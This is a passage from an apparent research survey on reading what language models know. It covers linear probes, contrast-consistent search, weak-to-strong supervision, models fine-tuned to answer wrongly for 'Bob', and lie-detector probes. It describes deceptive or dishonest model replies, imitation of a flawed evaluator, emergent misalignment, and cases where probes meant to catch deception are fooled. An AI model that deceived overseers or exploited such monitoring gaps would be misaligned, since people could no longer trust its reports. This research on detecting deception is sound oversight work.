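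*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), a study of ordinary fine-tuning, avoids the problem of comparing checkpoints by comparing different facts within one finished model. Mehri and Schütze started from relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. For example, if "crab" replaces "Europe", the model learns that Paris's emblem in a fictional book is a crab. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on some of the places and tested it on others, such as Munich. The training examples never mentioned continents, so the model could get the new places right only by using what it already knew about them.

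The experiment covered 70 relations in 11 models. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read each relation's original answers from the activations. Within each model, the probe's performance had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on the new places. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could state the original facts, the number of answers and examples, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text. The model's ability to state the facts was a weaker predictor. The models' wrong answers also matched the probe's top choices much more often than chance would explain.

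This suggests that fine-tuning depends more on linear encoding than the 82% in the five-way comparison implies. A model that can state a fact may still fail to build on it in fine-tuning if a probe can't read it. However, Mehri and Schütze gave the probe only the 16 directions in which the activations varied most, so their measure reflects salience as well as linearity. Their training labels were also all correct, so it's unclear whether the model would still get the same relations right if a supervisor mislabeled some examples.

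### What favours each method

The main disadvantage of a probe is that it loses accuracy when the encoding isn't linear. This loss averages ten points in Burns and colleagues' results, so a probe is more accurate only if label errors reduce fine-tuning's accuracy by over ten points more than they reduce the probe's. For simple factual statements like those Marks and Tegmark used, probes are often nearly perfect, so even a small difference in how much each method copies the supervisor's errors could determine which is more accurate. A researcher can estimate the loss by training both methods on correct labels for a similar task with known answers.

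Fine-tuning is more likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes, but a probe is safer only against mistakes that the strong model doesn't already represent. Using a probe may therefore help a good deal when the supervisor is a small model with idiosyncratic errors, but it helps much less when the supervisor is a person who holds a common misconception.

Probes take far less compute than fine-tuning. The model processes each item once, and the researcher can then fit thousands of probes to the saved activations, varying the layer, penalty or set of labels. Each fine-tuning run passes the data through the model again and adjusts its weights. A probe also leaves the model unchanged, which matters when the goal is to learn what a model in use represents as true while it is answering. A fine-tuned copy can judge the same answer, but its activations differ from those of the model that gave it.

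Access to middle layers gives a probe a smaller advantage over fine-tuning than it appears to, because fine-tuning can change the later layers so that they pass the answer on. The advantage arises when the answer is represented more linearly in the middle of the model than in the final layer, which is the layer a fine-tuned classifier reads. Choosing a probe's layer by its fit to the weak labels can also favour a layer that reproduces the supervisor's mistakes, as in the example with negated statements.

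A researcher who has some correct labels and many weak ones can combine the methods by fine-tuning on the weak labels, then training a final probe on the correct ones. Burns and colleagues reached 78% this way, although they don't report how many correct labels the probe needs. It may need far fewer than fine-tuning would, because a probe has few parameters compared with the whole model.

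## Searching for the truth direction without labels

A probe trained without a supervisor's labels can't copy the mistakes in them, so some researchers have tried to find the truth direction from unlabelled questions alone. They need some other way to pick one direction out of thousands. The best-known proposal relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a truth direction should give the two opposite scores. The search could still find common human misconceptions instead of the truth, because a model trained on human text may represent them in its activations.

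### Contrast-consistent search

A year before the weak-to-strong experiment, Burns, Ye and colleagues turned this idea into a method called *contrast-consistent search* in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method needs only a model's activations and a set of yes-or-no questions.

The researcher completes each question with both answers, which gives a *contrast pair* such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The activations at the last token are x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No". They differ because one completion is true and the other false, but also because the last words differ. To remove the effect of the last word, the method subtracts the average of each group:

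x̃⁺ = x⁺ − μ⁺

x̃⁻ = x⁻ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average over all the "Yes" completions and μ⁻ the average over all the "No" completions. Both groups now have an average of zero, so the last word alone no longer separates them.

A linear probe then gives each completion a probability of being true, p⁺ or p⁻. Training minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

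confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalizes any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability p⁺ of 0.9 and "No" a probability p⁻ of 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0.25. The method then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, so its final answer is yes.

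If the two probabilities swap places, the loss is still 0.05, but the answer changes to no. Training can therefore sort the answers into two groups without revealing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, which requires correct labels. They also describe a way to use logic to identify the true group. Two statements from different groups can't both be true, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts that statement in must be the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make the method fully unsupervised.

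A simpler variant skips the loss. It takes the difference x̃⁺ − x̃⁻ for every pair and finds the top principal component, the direction in which these differences vary most. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why this is so similar to contrast-consistent search. Let X and Y be the scores of the two completions along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction, so

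variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The two squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

Burns and colleagues tested both methods on ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. These are the averages over five models, including T5 and GPT-J:

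| Method | Use of correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | None | 67.2% |
| Top principal component | Only to choose the sign | 70.1% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Only to choose the sign | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | For training | 83.7% |

Contrast-consistent search was four points more accurate than asking the model directly, but its special loss contributed only about one of those points. The researchers also tried putting absurd answers to unrelated questions in front of each prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly, whereas the accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in front of the prompt had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared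 that the method can find what a model knows even when its output is wrong.

All the datasets had equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that the method may depend on this balance, in which case it isn't truly unsupervised. Imbalance can do harm in the subtraction step. Suppose truth contributes 1 to a true completion and −1 to a false one, and that the right answer is yes for 90% of the questions. The "Yes" completions then average 0.8 along the truth direction. Subtracting this average leaves 0.2 for the true ones and −1.8 for the false ones, and the variance due to truth falls from 1 to 0.36. If every answer were yes, the subtraction would remove truth's contribution entirely. Shuffling the order of two candidate answers restores the balance in some tasks, but otherwise a researcher would need to know the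 answers to balance the questions.

### What a random probe scores

Choosing the sign on the test set prevents any method from scoring below 50%. Two useless probes with accuracies of 30% and 70% average 50%, but each scores 70% after its sign is chosen this way.

The effect is largest when truth is salient. Suppose truth explains a share r of the variance of the pair differences, and the rest is normally distributed noise spread evenly over many dimensions. A probe pointing in a random direction, with its sign chosen afterwards, then has an average accuracy of

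1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(r / (1 − r))

The expected accuracy of a random, untrained probe is 65% when truth explains a fifth of the variance and 75% when it explains half. Such probes have averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. A score of 71% is therefore hard to interpret without a random probe's score on the same questions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) includes this baseline, and so do Canavan and colleagues.

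### Any feature of the questions can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues also challenged the logic behind contrast-consistent search. Their first theorem shows that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature could be anything, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

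p⁺ = h(q)

p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The proof only requires substituting these values into the loss:

consistency = (h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q))))² = (h(q) − h(q))² = 0

confidence = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

The confidence term is zero because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0. Neither term of the loss can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's final answer is the average of h(q) and 1 − (1 − h(q)), which is h(q), so it answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters.

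Real probes never reach a loss of zero, because the logistic function never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem covers them. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss as the original. To construct it, replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value on every question where the original probe disagrees with the desired sorting. This theorem needs a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form favours low probabilities:

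confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express these solutions or that training will find them. A linear probe can detect whether the number of letters is even only if the activations encode this in a suitable form, and most arbitrary features probably aren't encoded that way. But the theorems do show that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. If contrast-consistent search works, it must be because of which features the model encodes linearly and how salient they are.

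### Random words and Alice's opinions

To test what the methods find, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to existing datasets. Their main model was Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and they ran each method from 50 random starts. Besides the two methods above, they tested k-means, which divides the pair differences into two clusters.

In one experiment, the model had to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, and every prompt ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In another, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative, from a character called Alice. A third used short texts about companies, animals, films and other topics. The prompt included examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, named the topic correctly unless it was a company, but it didn't include her answer for the new text. A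 probe could therefore learn either the topic or the answer Alice would give.

| Distraction | Contrast-consistent search | Top principal component and k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | The word, in many runs | The word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion |
| Alice's implied opinion | Alice's answer in almost half of the runs | The correct topic |

With the random words, all three methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Logistic regression on correct labels still worked well in all these experiments, so the activations encoded the right answers linearly, but the three methods had found a more prominent feature instead.

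A probe can pick up "Banana" even though the word appears in both halves of a contrast pair. A direction that tracked only the word would give both completions the same score, and the consistency term would penalize it. Laurito and colleagues explain that the model may also represent a combination of the word and the answer. Let v be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let a be 1 for the completion "positive" and −1 for "negative". If the activations encode the product av, its value is v for the "positive" completion and −v for the "negative" one. The product averages zero within each group of completions, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't change it. The difference within each pair is 2v, which separates "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

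The result with Alice's stated opinion may have a similar explanation, that the probe tracked only whether the last word matched the word in Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that they can't rule this out. The implied opinion is closer to a real belief, since no word in the new text reveals it, but that result is also the weakest. Farquhar and colleagues didn't see it in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce it in three other models. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the random words also had less effect than in Chinchilla, and Alice's stated opinion had a clear effect only when repeated several times.

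Even ordinary changes in prompt wording affected accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Adding an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths raised accuracy, especially for the top principal component and k-means. The instruction contained no facts about the questions, so it must have changed how the model processed them or how salient the answers were. Without labels, a researcher couldn't tell which prompt gave higher accuracy.

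### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues propose a fix called *cluster normalization*. They average the two activations of each pair, cluster these averages, and apply the subtraction step separately within each cluster.

In the example with random words, truth cancels out of a pair's average because one completion is true and the other false. The product av also cancels, but the word remains, so the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, v is always 1, so av equals a and is the same for every "positive" completion. Subtracting the group average therefore removes av, but it doesn't remove truth, which still varies within the cluster.

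With random words, this repair raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of the top principal component from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. With Alice's stated opinion, contrast-consistent search improved from 56% to 77%, but the top principal component only went from 68% to 69%. The repair barely changed the effect of prompt wording.

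The method can't remove a belief that differs from the truth only on some subjects. In the experiment with companies, the clusters might separate texts about companies from the rest. Within the company cluster, Alice's answer is always the opposite of the true one, so it varies as much as truth does and remains after the subtraction. A common misconception about one subject would remain for the same reason. Laurito and colleagues say they don't solve the problem of separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

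### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a different approach. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, doesn't search the activations for a direction. It has the model label the examples itself, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

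P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the researchers show the model all the other examples with their labels and record the logarithm of the probability it gives to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. If four labels each have a probability of 0.9 given the other three, P(D) is about −0.42, compared with −2.77 if each probability is 0.5. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the method sometimes gives every example the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict.

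Trying every possible set of labels is infeasible, so the search starts with about eight random labels and repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape a poor start, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The labels are words such as "True" and "False", whose meaning the model has already learned, so the sign is much less of a problem than in contrast-consistent search.

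Wen and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, on solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and on pairs of chatbot replies from the Alpaca dataset. They used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics problems and 70 billion for the other two datasets.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Fine-tuning on people's or correct labels |
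|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Chatbot replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per pair) |

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe, while this method fine-tunes the whole model, so comparing them isn't entirely fair. The comparison with fine-tuning on labels is more informative. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, the method reached about 80% accuracy, as did training on correct labels, while people reached only 60%. Weak supervision is meant for tasks like this, where the model is more capable than its supervisors, and here the model did better than people without any help from them.

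The mistakes in these labels were also less harmful than random ones. Wen and colleagues took the correct labels, flipped enough at random to match the accuracy of the model's own labels, and gave both sets to Llama models as examples in the prompt. The model's own labels worked better every time. In the earlier experiments with supervisors' labels, by contrast, systematic mistakes did more harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better, because random mistakes contradict what it can work out.

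Good human labels still helped on some tasks. The researchers used the method to train a reward model, which scores replies during further training, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. On two difficult tests, most of the reward models were close to chance, but one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

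To show where the method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who loves poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, counted that one as better, and tested whether the method could pick it. The method did no better than guessing. The model surely represented which poem mentioned the sun, but it had no information that this made a poem better. The method's labels may well have been coherent under some other idea of a good poem. A handful of labels, even with a few mistakes, could have identified the right feature.

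### Salience without proof of truth

Unlike a probe trained on correct labels, an unsupervised method needs truth to be salient as well as linearly encoded. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues with an older model, T5-11B, logistic regression could classify texts by topic, but every unsupervised method was close to chance. The answer was linearly encoded but not salient enough for those methods to find. When an unsupervised method succeeds, truth is probably among the most salient features for that dataset and prompt. This is useful to know before training on weak labels, because a difference-in-means probe also needs truth to be salient. But truth may be less salient in a different dataset, and Canavan and colleagues found no unsupervised method that was reliable when other features were more salient.

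Success is much weaker evidence that the method has found truth itself. Someone who believes the Earth is flat also believes it isn't round, so that person's beliefs can satisfy the consistency term as well as the truth does. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and labels that follow one group's beliefs might also predict one another well. The 91% on TruthfulQA shows that the model's labels didn't simply follow popular misconceptions, but the test covers only misconceptions that its makers already knew to be false. Nobody could build such a test for mistakes that everyone makes, though researchers can imitate the problem with models like those that answer wrongly for Bob.

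One compromise is to search for several candidate directions without labels, then use weak labels only to choose among them. This would settle the sign of the truth direction, because labels that are mostly right match it more often than they match its reverse. But if one of the candidates tracks what the labeller believes, it will match the weak labels better than the truth direction does, and the method will choose it instead.

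## Telling a truth direction from a belief direction

Accurate labels don't guarantee that a probe reads truth and not belief, because people can label most reliably where common belief is already right. Every statement falls into one of four groups:

| | Widely believed | Widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France | The Earth is nearest the Sun in January |
| False | Summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun | Paris is the capital of Germany |

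Truth and belief agree on statements that are true and believed, or false and disbelieved. Researchers who need undisputed labels naturally choose these statements, such as ones about the locations of large cities.

The earlier model with two perpendicular features, of strengths s_t and s_b, applies here too. Truth is still t, but b is now 1 if people believe the statement and −1 if they don't. A probe with weights w_t and w_b on the two axes gives

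score = w_t s_t t + w_b s_b b

On the diagonal, where belief b equals truth t, the score is (w_t s_t + w_b s_b) t, so the weights affect it only through the sum in brackets. A probe can therefore fit the labels perfectly by reading truth alone, belief alone, or any mixture of the two. More labels from the diagonal won't distinguish these probes.

The training method determines whether the probe follows truth or belief when the two conflict. The difference in means makes w_t and w_b proportional to s_t and s_b, so the probe follows the stronger feature. The earlier condition on truth's strength therefore applies even when every label is correct. Logistic regression with a penalty on the size of w also relies more on the stronger feature, because this lets it fit the labels with smaller weights.

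*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the earlier argument about the direct translator and the human simulator. Even if the training feedback contains no mistakes, a method that treats equally capable systems alike may produce one that imitates the evaluator. When the feedback contains mistakes that a system can learn to predict, the highest-scoring system is always an imitator.

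These theorems cover methods that judge a system only by its behaviour. A probe's training also depends on how the model represents each feature, so it could favour truth, depending on the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it can then answer as an ideal evaluator would.

### Which feature is likely to be stronger

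In their 2023 paper on weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues use *imitation saliency* for the danger described earlier, that a strong model represents human judgement so prominently that a student learns to reproduce it instead of the truth. They expect the problem to grow as models get better at predicting people. To check how serious it is, they suggest having third-grade pupils supervise today's strongest models and comparing the results with those from small-model supervisors.

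The same paper also gives a reason for hope. A model that can write complicated code should have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, and that may be salient because the model needs it to write the code. Truth is also more useful than any one person's beliefs for predicting text by many different authors.

The feature that researchers call truth may be agreement with most of the training text, as in the mechanism of Ravfogel and colleagues. This can differ from popular opinion, because most people who write about a subject such as the cause of the seasons know it, so the text may be right even where most people are wrong. But if nobody has noticed an error, most of the text will contain it too, and a direction that tracks that majority will be wrong.

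### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on whether a probe keeps reporting the truth when a model's output is false. They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, each with a rule that produces somewhat plausible mistakes. They then fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow the faulty rule when it names Bob. These are five of the rules:

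| Question | Bob answers yes if |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's most populous city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | It lies east of the Greenwich meridian |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | The answer appears in the accompanying text |
| Did this author write the book? | The author's first name is right |
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |

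The other datasets cover city populations, product reviews, whether one sentence implies another, and four more kinds of arithmetic.

The researchers trained probes only on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob, where only a probe that had learned the truth would stay accurate. Their version of PGR is 0 when a probe's AUROC equals that of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and 1 when it equals that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In a harder version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

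| Probe | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap, and 75% on the harder questions. The correct answers were almost as easy to decode from the activations in Bob's prompts as in Alice's. A probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on the harder questions, compared with 0.867 in Alice's prompts.

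In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. These probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers in Alice's prompts, where the model's output was correct. The activations seem to carry both the truth and Bob's version of it, whoever the prompt names. A probe trained on Bob's answers could therefore fit his mistakes by using a direction that already exists in the activations.

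Middle layers worked best. In later layers, a probe trained on Alice's prompts sometimes switched to Bob's mistakes, probably because those layers prepare the model's next token and strongly represent the answer it is about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that met the condition

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, this rule picks the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. It needs labels only for Alice's prompts. But an early layer isn't always safe. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction that mixes truth with negation was strongest in fairly early layers.

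The two unsupervised methods rarely switched to the model's output, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. However, they got much worse when the researchers trained them on all the prompts, easy and hard, from both Alice and Bob. On Bob's hard questions, PGR fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for contrast-consistent search and to 0.36 for the top principal component. The main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can learn from questions nobody can label, but including such questions in the training data hurt both methods here.

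Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual prompts without having seen any of Bob's. It records the probe scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fits a normal distribution to them, and measures how far a new item lies from that distribution. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. Such a detector can detect a change in how a model reaches its answers, but if the model relied on a false belief all along, there would be no change to detect. The researchers say their experiments don't cover this case.

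The quirky models are also an easier test than weak supervision in another way. The probes learned from correct labels for questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, so the labels fitted the truth and the model's output equally well but Bob's beliefs less well. The experiment can therefore distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks output, but it doesn't show what a probe would learn if every training label fitted both truth and belief. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules that the researchers added by fine-tuning, whereas a human misconception comes from pretraining, where it appears in many contexts and without a name to mark it.

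### When another feature is more salient

In a 2026 study, Canavan and colleagues tested features that a pretrained model already represents. Some of their methods prompt the model, either by asking it directly or by showing it examples that it has labelled itself over several rounds. Others are probes, including contrast-consistent search, the top principal component, and a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers used supervised probes and prompts with correct labels as upper bounds.

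The experiment with the professor's opinion, described earlier, was part of this study. The opinion carried no information about which solution was right, so a method that followed it was treating someone's belief as the answer. Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalization didn't noticeably help.

Canavan and colleagues tested statements from LIAR, a dataset drawn from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for whether it was correct and an unrelated label for its political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's predictions still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles built from many principal components.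 On online comments, most methods' predictions matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the sexual explicitness labels, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that political leaning is probably more salient than factual correctness in these statements. Alternatively, Llama 3.1 8B may not know whether many of them are correct, in which case no method could recover much knowledge of their truth from it. Either way, a researcher who trusted the prompt's wording would have thought the classifier detected truth when it detected political leaning.

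They also tested unbalanced training sets, which are common in practice. Contrast-consistent search and the top principal component did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected. But both methods did at least as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set, which is surprising because subtracting the group averages should remove the truth signal in both cases.

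The other was a set of questions with no correct answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements and gave them to Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and neutral scores to the value judgements. They measured what share of the total variance in scores came from variation among the mathematics scores. This share is 50% if both kinds of item have the same distribution of scores, and it approaches 100% if the value judgements all get neutral scores. It stayed below 60% for every method that had no correct labels for the task, even though some of these methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

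The ensembles combined up to 256 random probes or principal components. One version weighted each by its agreement with the rest, and another by its performance on the easier task. They worked despite some of the distracting features but weren't reliable. Agreement isn't a safe guide when most of the candidates track the same salient feature. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or training on a weak supervisor's labels, so their results show which features a probe can pick up instead of truth, but not how often training on weak labels would cause this.

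### Claims that people used to believe

A separate truth direction would show up most clearly in false statements that differ only in whether people believe them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes close to this design by using beliefs from the past. The study covers 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, with 120 statements of each kind per persona. Before any role-play, a truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B gave three of the four groups these average scores:

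| | Accepted in the persona's era | Rejected in the persona's era |
|---|---|---|
| True today | Facts accepted then and now: 0.41 | For example, germ theory before the 1850s |
| False today | For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves": −1.10 | Invented events and errors already exposed at the time: −0.97 |

False claims that people in the persona's era would have accepted scored slightly lower than false claims they would have rejected. If the probe tracked their beliefs, the claim about the aether should have scored well above the invented events. In a separate comparison, truths rejected in that era scored only 0.24 below truths accepted at the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

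The researchers trained a second probe to tell the two kinds of false claim apart. It was right 95.2% of the time, so the model represents something about which falsehoods the persona would have endorsed. But the cosine similarity between this probe's direction and the truth probe's was −0.003, no larger than expected between two random directions. A model can therefore represent truth and endorsement along nearly perpendicular directions, as the two-feature derivation assumes.

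However, the claim that the aether exists is false and hardly anyone believes it today, so a probe that tracked current scientific opinion would give the same scores as one that tracked truth. The study shows that a truth probe needn't follow the beliefs of 1882, but it can't rule out that the probe follows current scientific opinion. The endorsement probe may also have learned something simpler than endorsement, since superseded theories may sound different from invented events.

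The study also examined what happens when the model adopts a persona. With a prompt describing the character, Llama answered every identity question in character. Truth scores fell for true and false statements alike, but less for falsehoods the persona would have believed. Those falsehoods never reached the range of true statements. The researchers also measured how far different kinds of fine-tuning raised the scores of false claims, on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1:

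| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | False claims tested | Rise in truth score | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | Beliefs of the persona's era | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer course of character training | Beliefs of the persona's era | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful advice | Mainly denial or praise of historical atrocities | 0.28 | 56% |

The defence rate for harmful advice covers a wider range of false claims. Fine-tuning on such advice produces *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. It also rotated the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the probes trained before and after. A direction that separated truth from belief in the original model may therefore not do so after further training, including fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels.

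*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* criticizes the role-play study for placing the false statements in the user's turn, which leaves it unclear whether the model would have made them itself. The role-play researchers report that their results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's turn.

### Scoring only the cases where truth and belief differ

The experiments so far suggest a practical test, which is to score the probe only on statements whose truth is settled but about which common belief is wrong. The probe's AUROC on these statements will be near 1 if it tracks truth and near 0 if it tracks belief.

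The relevant beliefs are those of the person who supplied the weak labels. A researcher can give that person questions with known answers and keep the ones the person gets wrong. At the same 80% accuracy, the science labeller from the first example would get about 200 of 1,000 such questions wrong. A list of popular misconceptions is an easier substitute, but it will miss the labeller's individual mistakes and include misconceptions the labeller doesn't share.

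The test needs both false statements that people believe and true ones that they don't. With only popular falsehoods, a probe that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The two groups should also match in wording and topic, or the probe could tell them apart without using truth. The researcher should also check that the strong model gives the right answers when asked in an ordinary way. If it doesn't, a low score may be due to the model's ignorance rather than the direction the probe found.

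*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes a small version of this test. The prompt tells the model to play someone who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it. The true answer is then always the one Nora disbelieves. These are some of the results for linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and Spanish words | 0.621 |
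| The same statements, placed in the model's own turn | 0.791 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.640 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 1.000 |
| One pair of answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.000 |

These linear probes all read the same model, but they range from perfect agreement with the truth to perfect agreement with Nora. The probe in the top row learned from statements where truth and belief agree, and it scores between these extremes. An unfamiliar format can't fully explain its intermediate score, because the same probe reached 0.982 in a similar test where the true answer was the less probable one.

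In principle, a researcher could also use the conflicting cases for training. Suppose they make up a share q of the training items and have correct labels. The difference-in-means probe then gives the right answer on them if

s_t² > (1 − 2q) s_b²

If belief is twice as strong as truth, q has to be above 37.5%, which is far more than a researcher is likely to find. With the covariance correction, q only has to be a little over 4% when s_t = 1, s_b = 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 along each axis. The same correction made the probe reproduce systematic errors in the labels, because it turns the probe toward whatever best predicts the labels. The truth is the best predictor when the labels are correct and include some conflicting cases.

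*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports a new probe that uses a similar idea. Its training data include prompts that tell the model to answer wrongly, with both the true and the false answer labelled according to the facts. In these examples, the true answer disobeys the prompt and is improbable. The probe, a logistic regression, scored 1.000 on Nora's beliefs, although its training examples concerned instructions, not beliefs. It also scored 1.000 in a test where only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. The probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words scored 0.070 on that test, so it had mostly learned to recognize obedience.

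Passing such a test rules out only the alternatives that the test includes. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on Nora's beliefs, improbable answers and formatting instructions. But when the researchers gave the model a persona such as a flat-earther and inserted both true and false answers, the same probe's AUROC was 0.171. Some other feature, which the study didn't identify, must have affected its scores.

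Like TruthfulQA, this test can cover only mistakes that somebody has already corrected, and the corrections are probably in the strong model's training text. A probe that tracks expert opinion, or the majority of what people have written, could therefore pass. If a probe got all 300 items right, a researcher could be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of similar items. That estimate doesn't extend to undiscovered errors, because the experts are wrong about those too and no one can supply a correct label to separate their belief from the truth.

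A closer test would use a model trained only on text from before some discovery. Researchers could probe it on claims on which all of that text is wrong, as later evidence showed. The model might never have worked out the right answers, and then its activations wouldn't contain them for the probe to find. But a success would be informative, because the probe couldn't have obtained the answers from anyone's stated belief.

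## Whether the direction carries over to harder questions and new tasks

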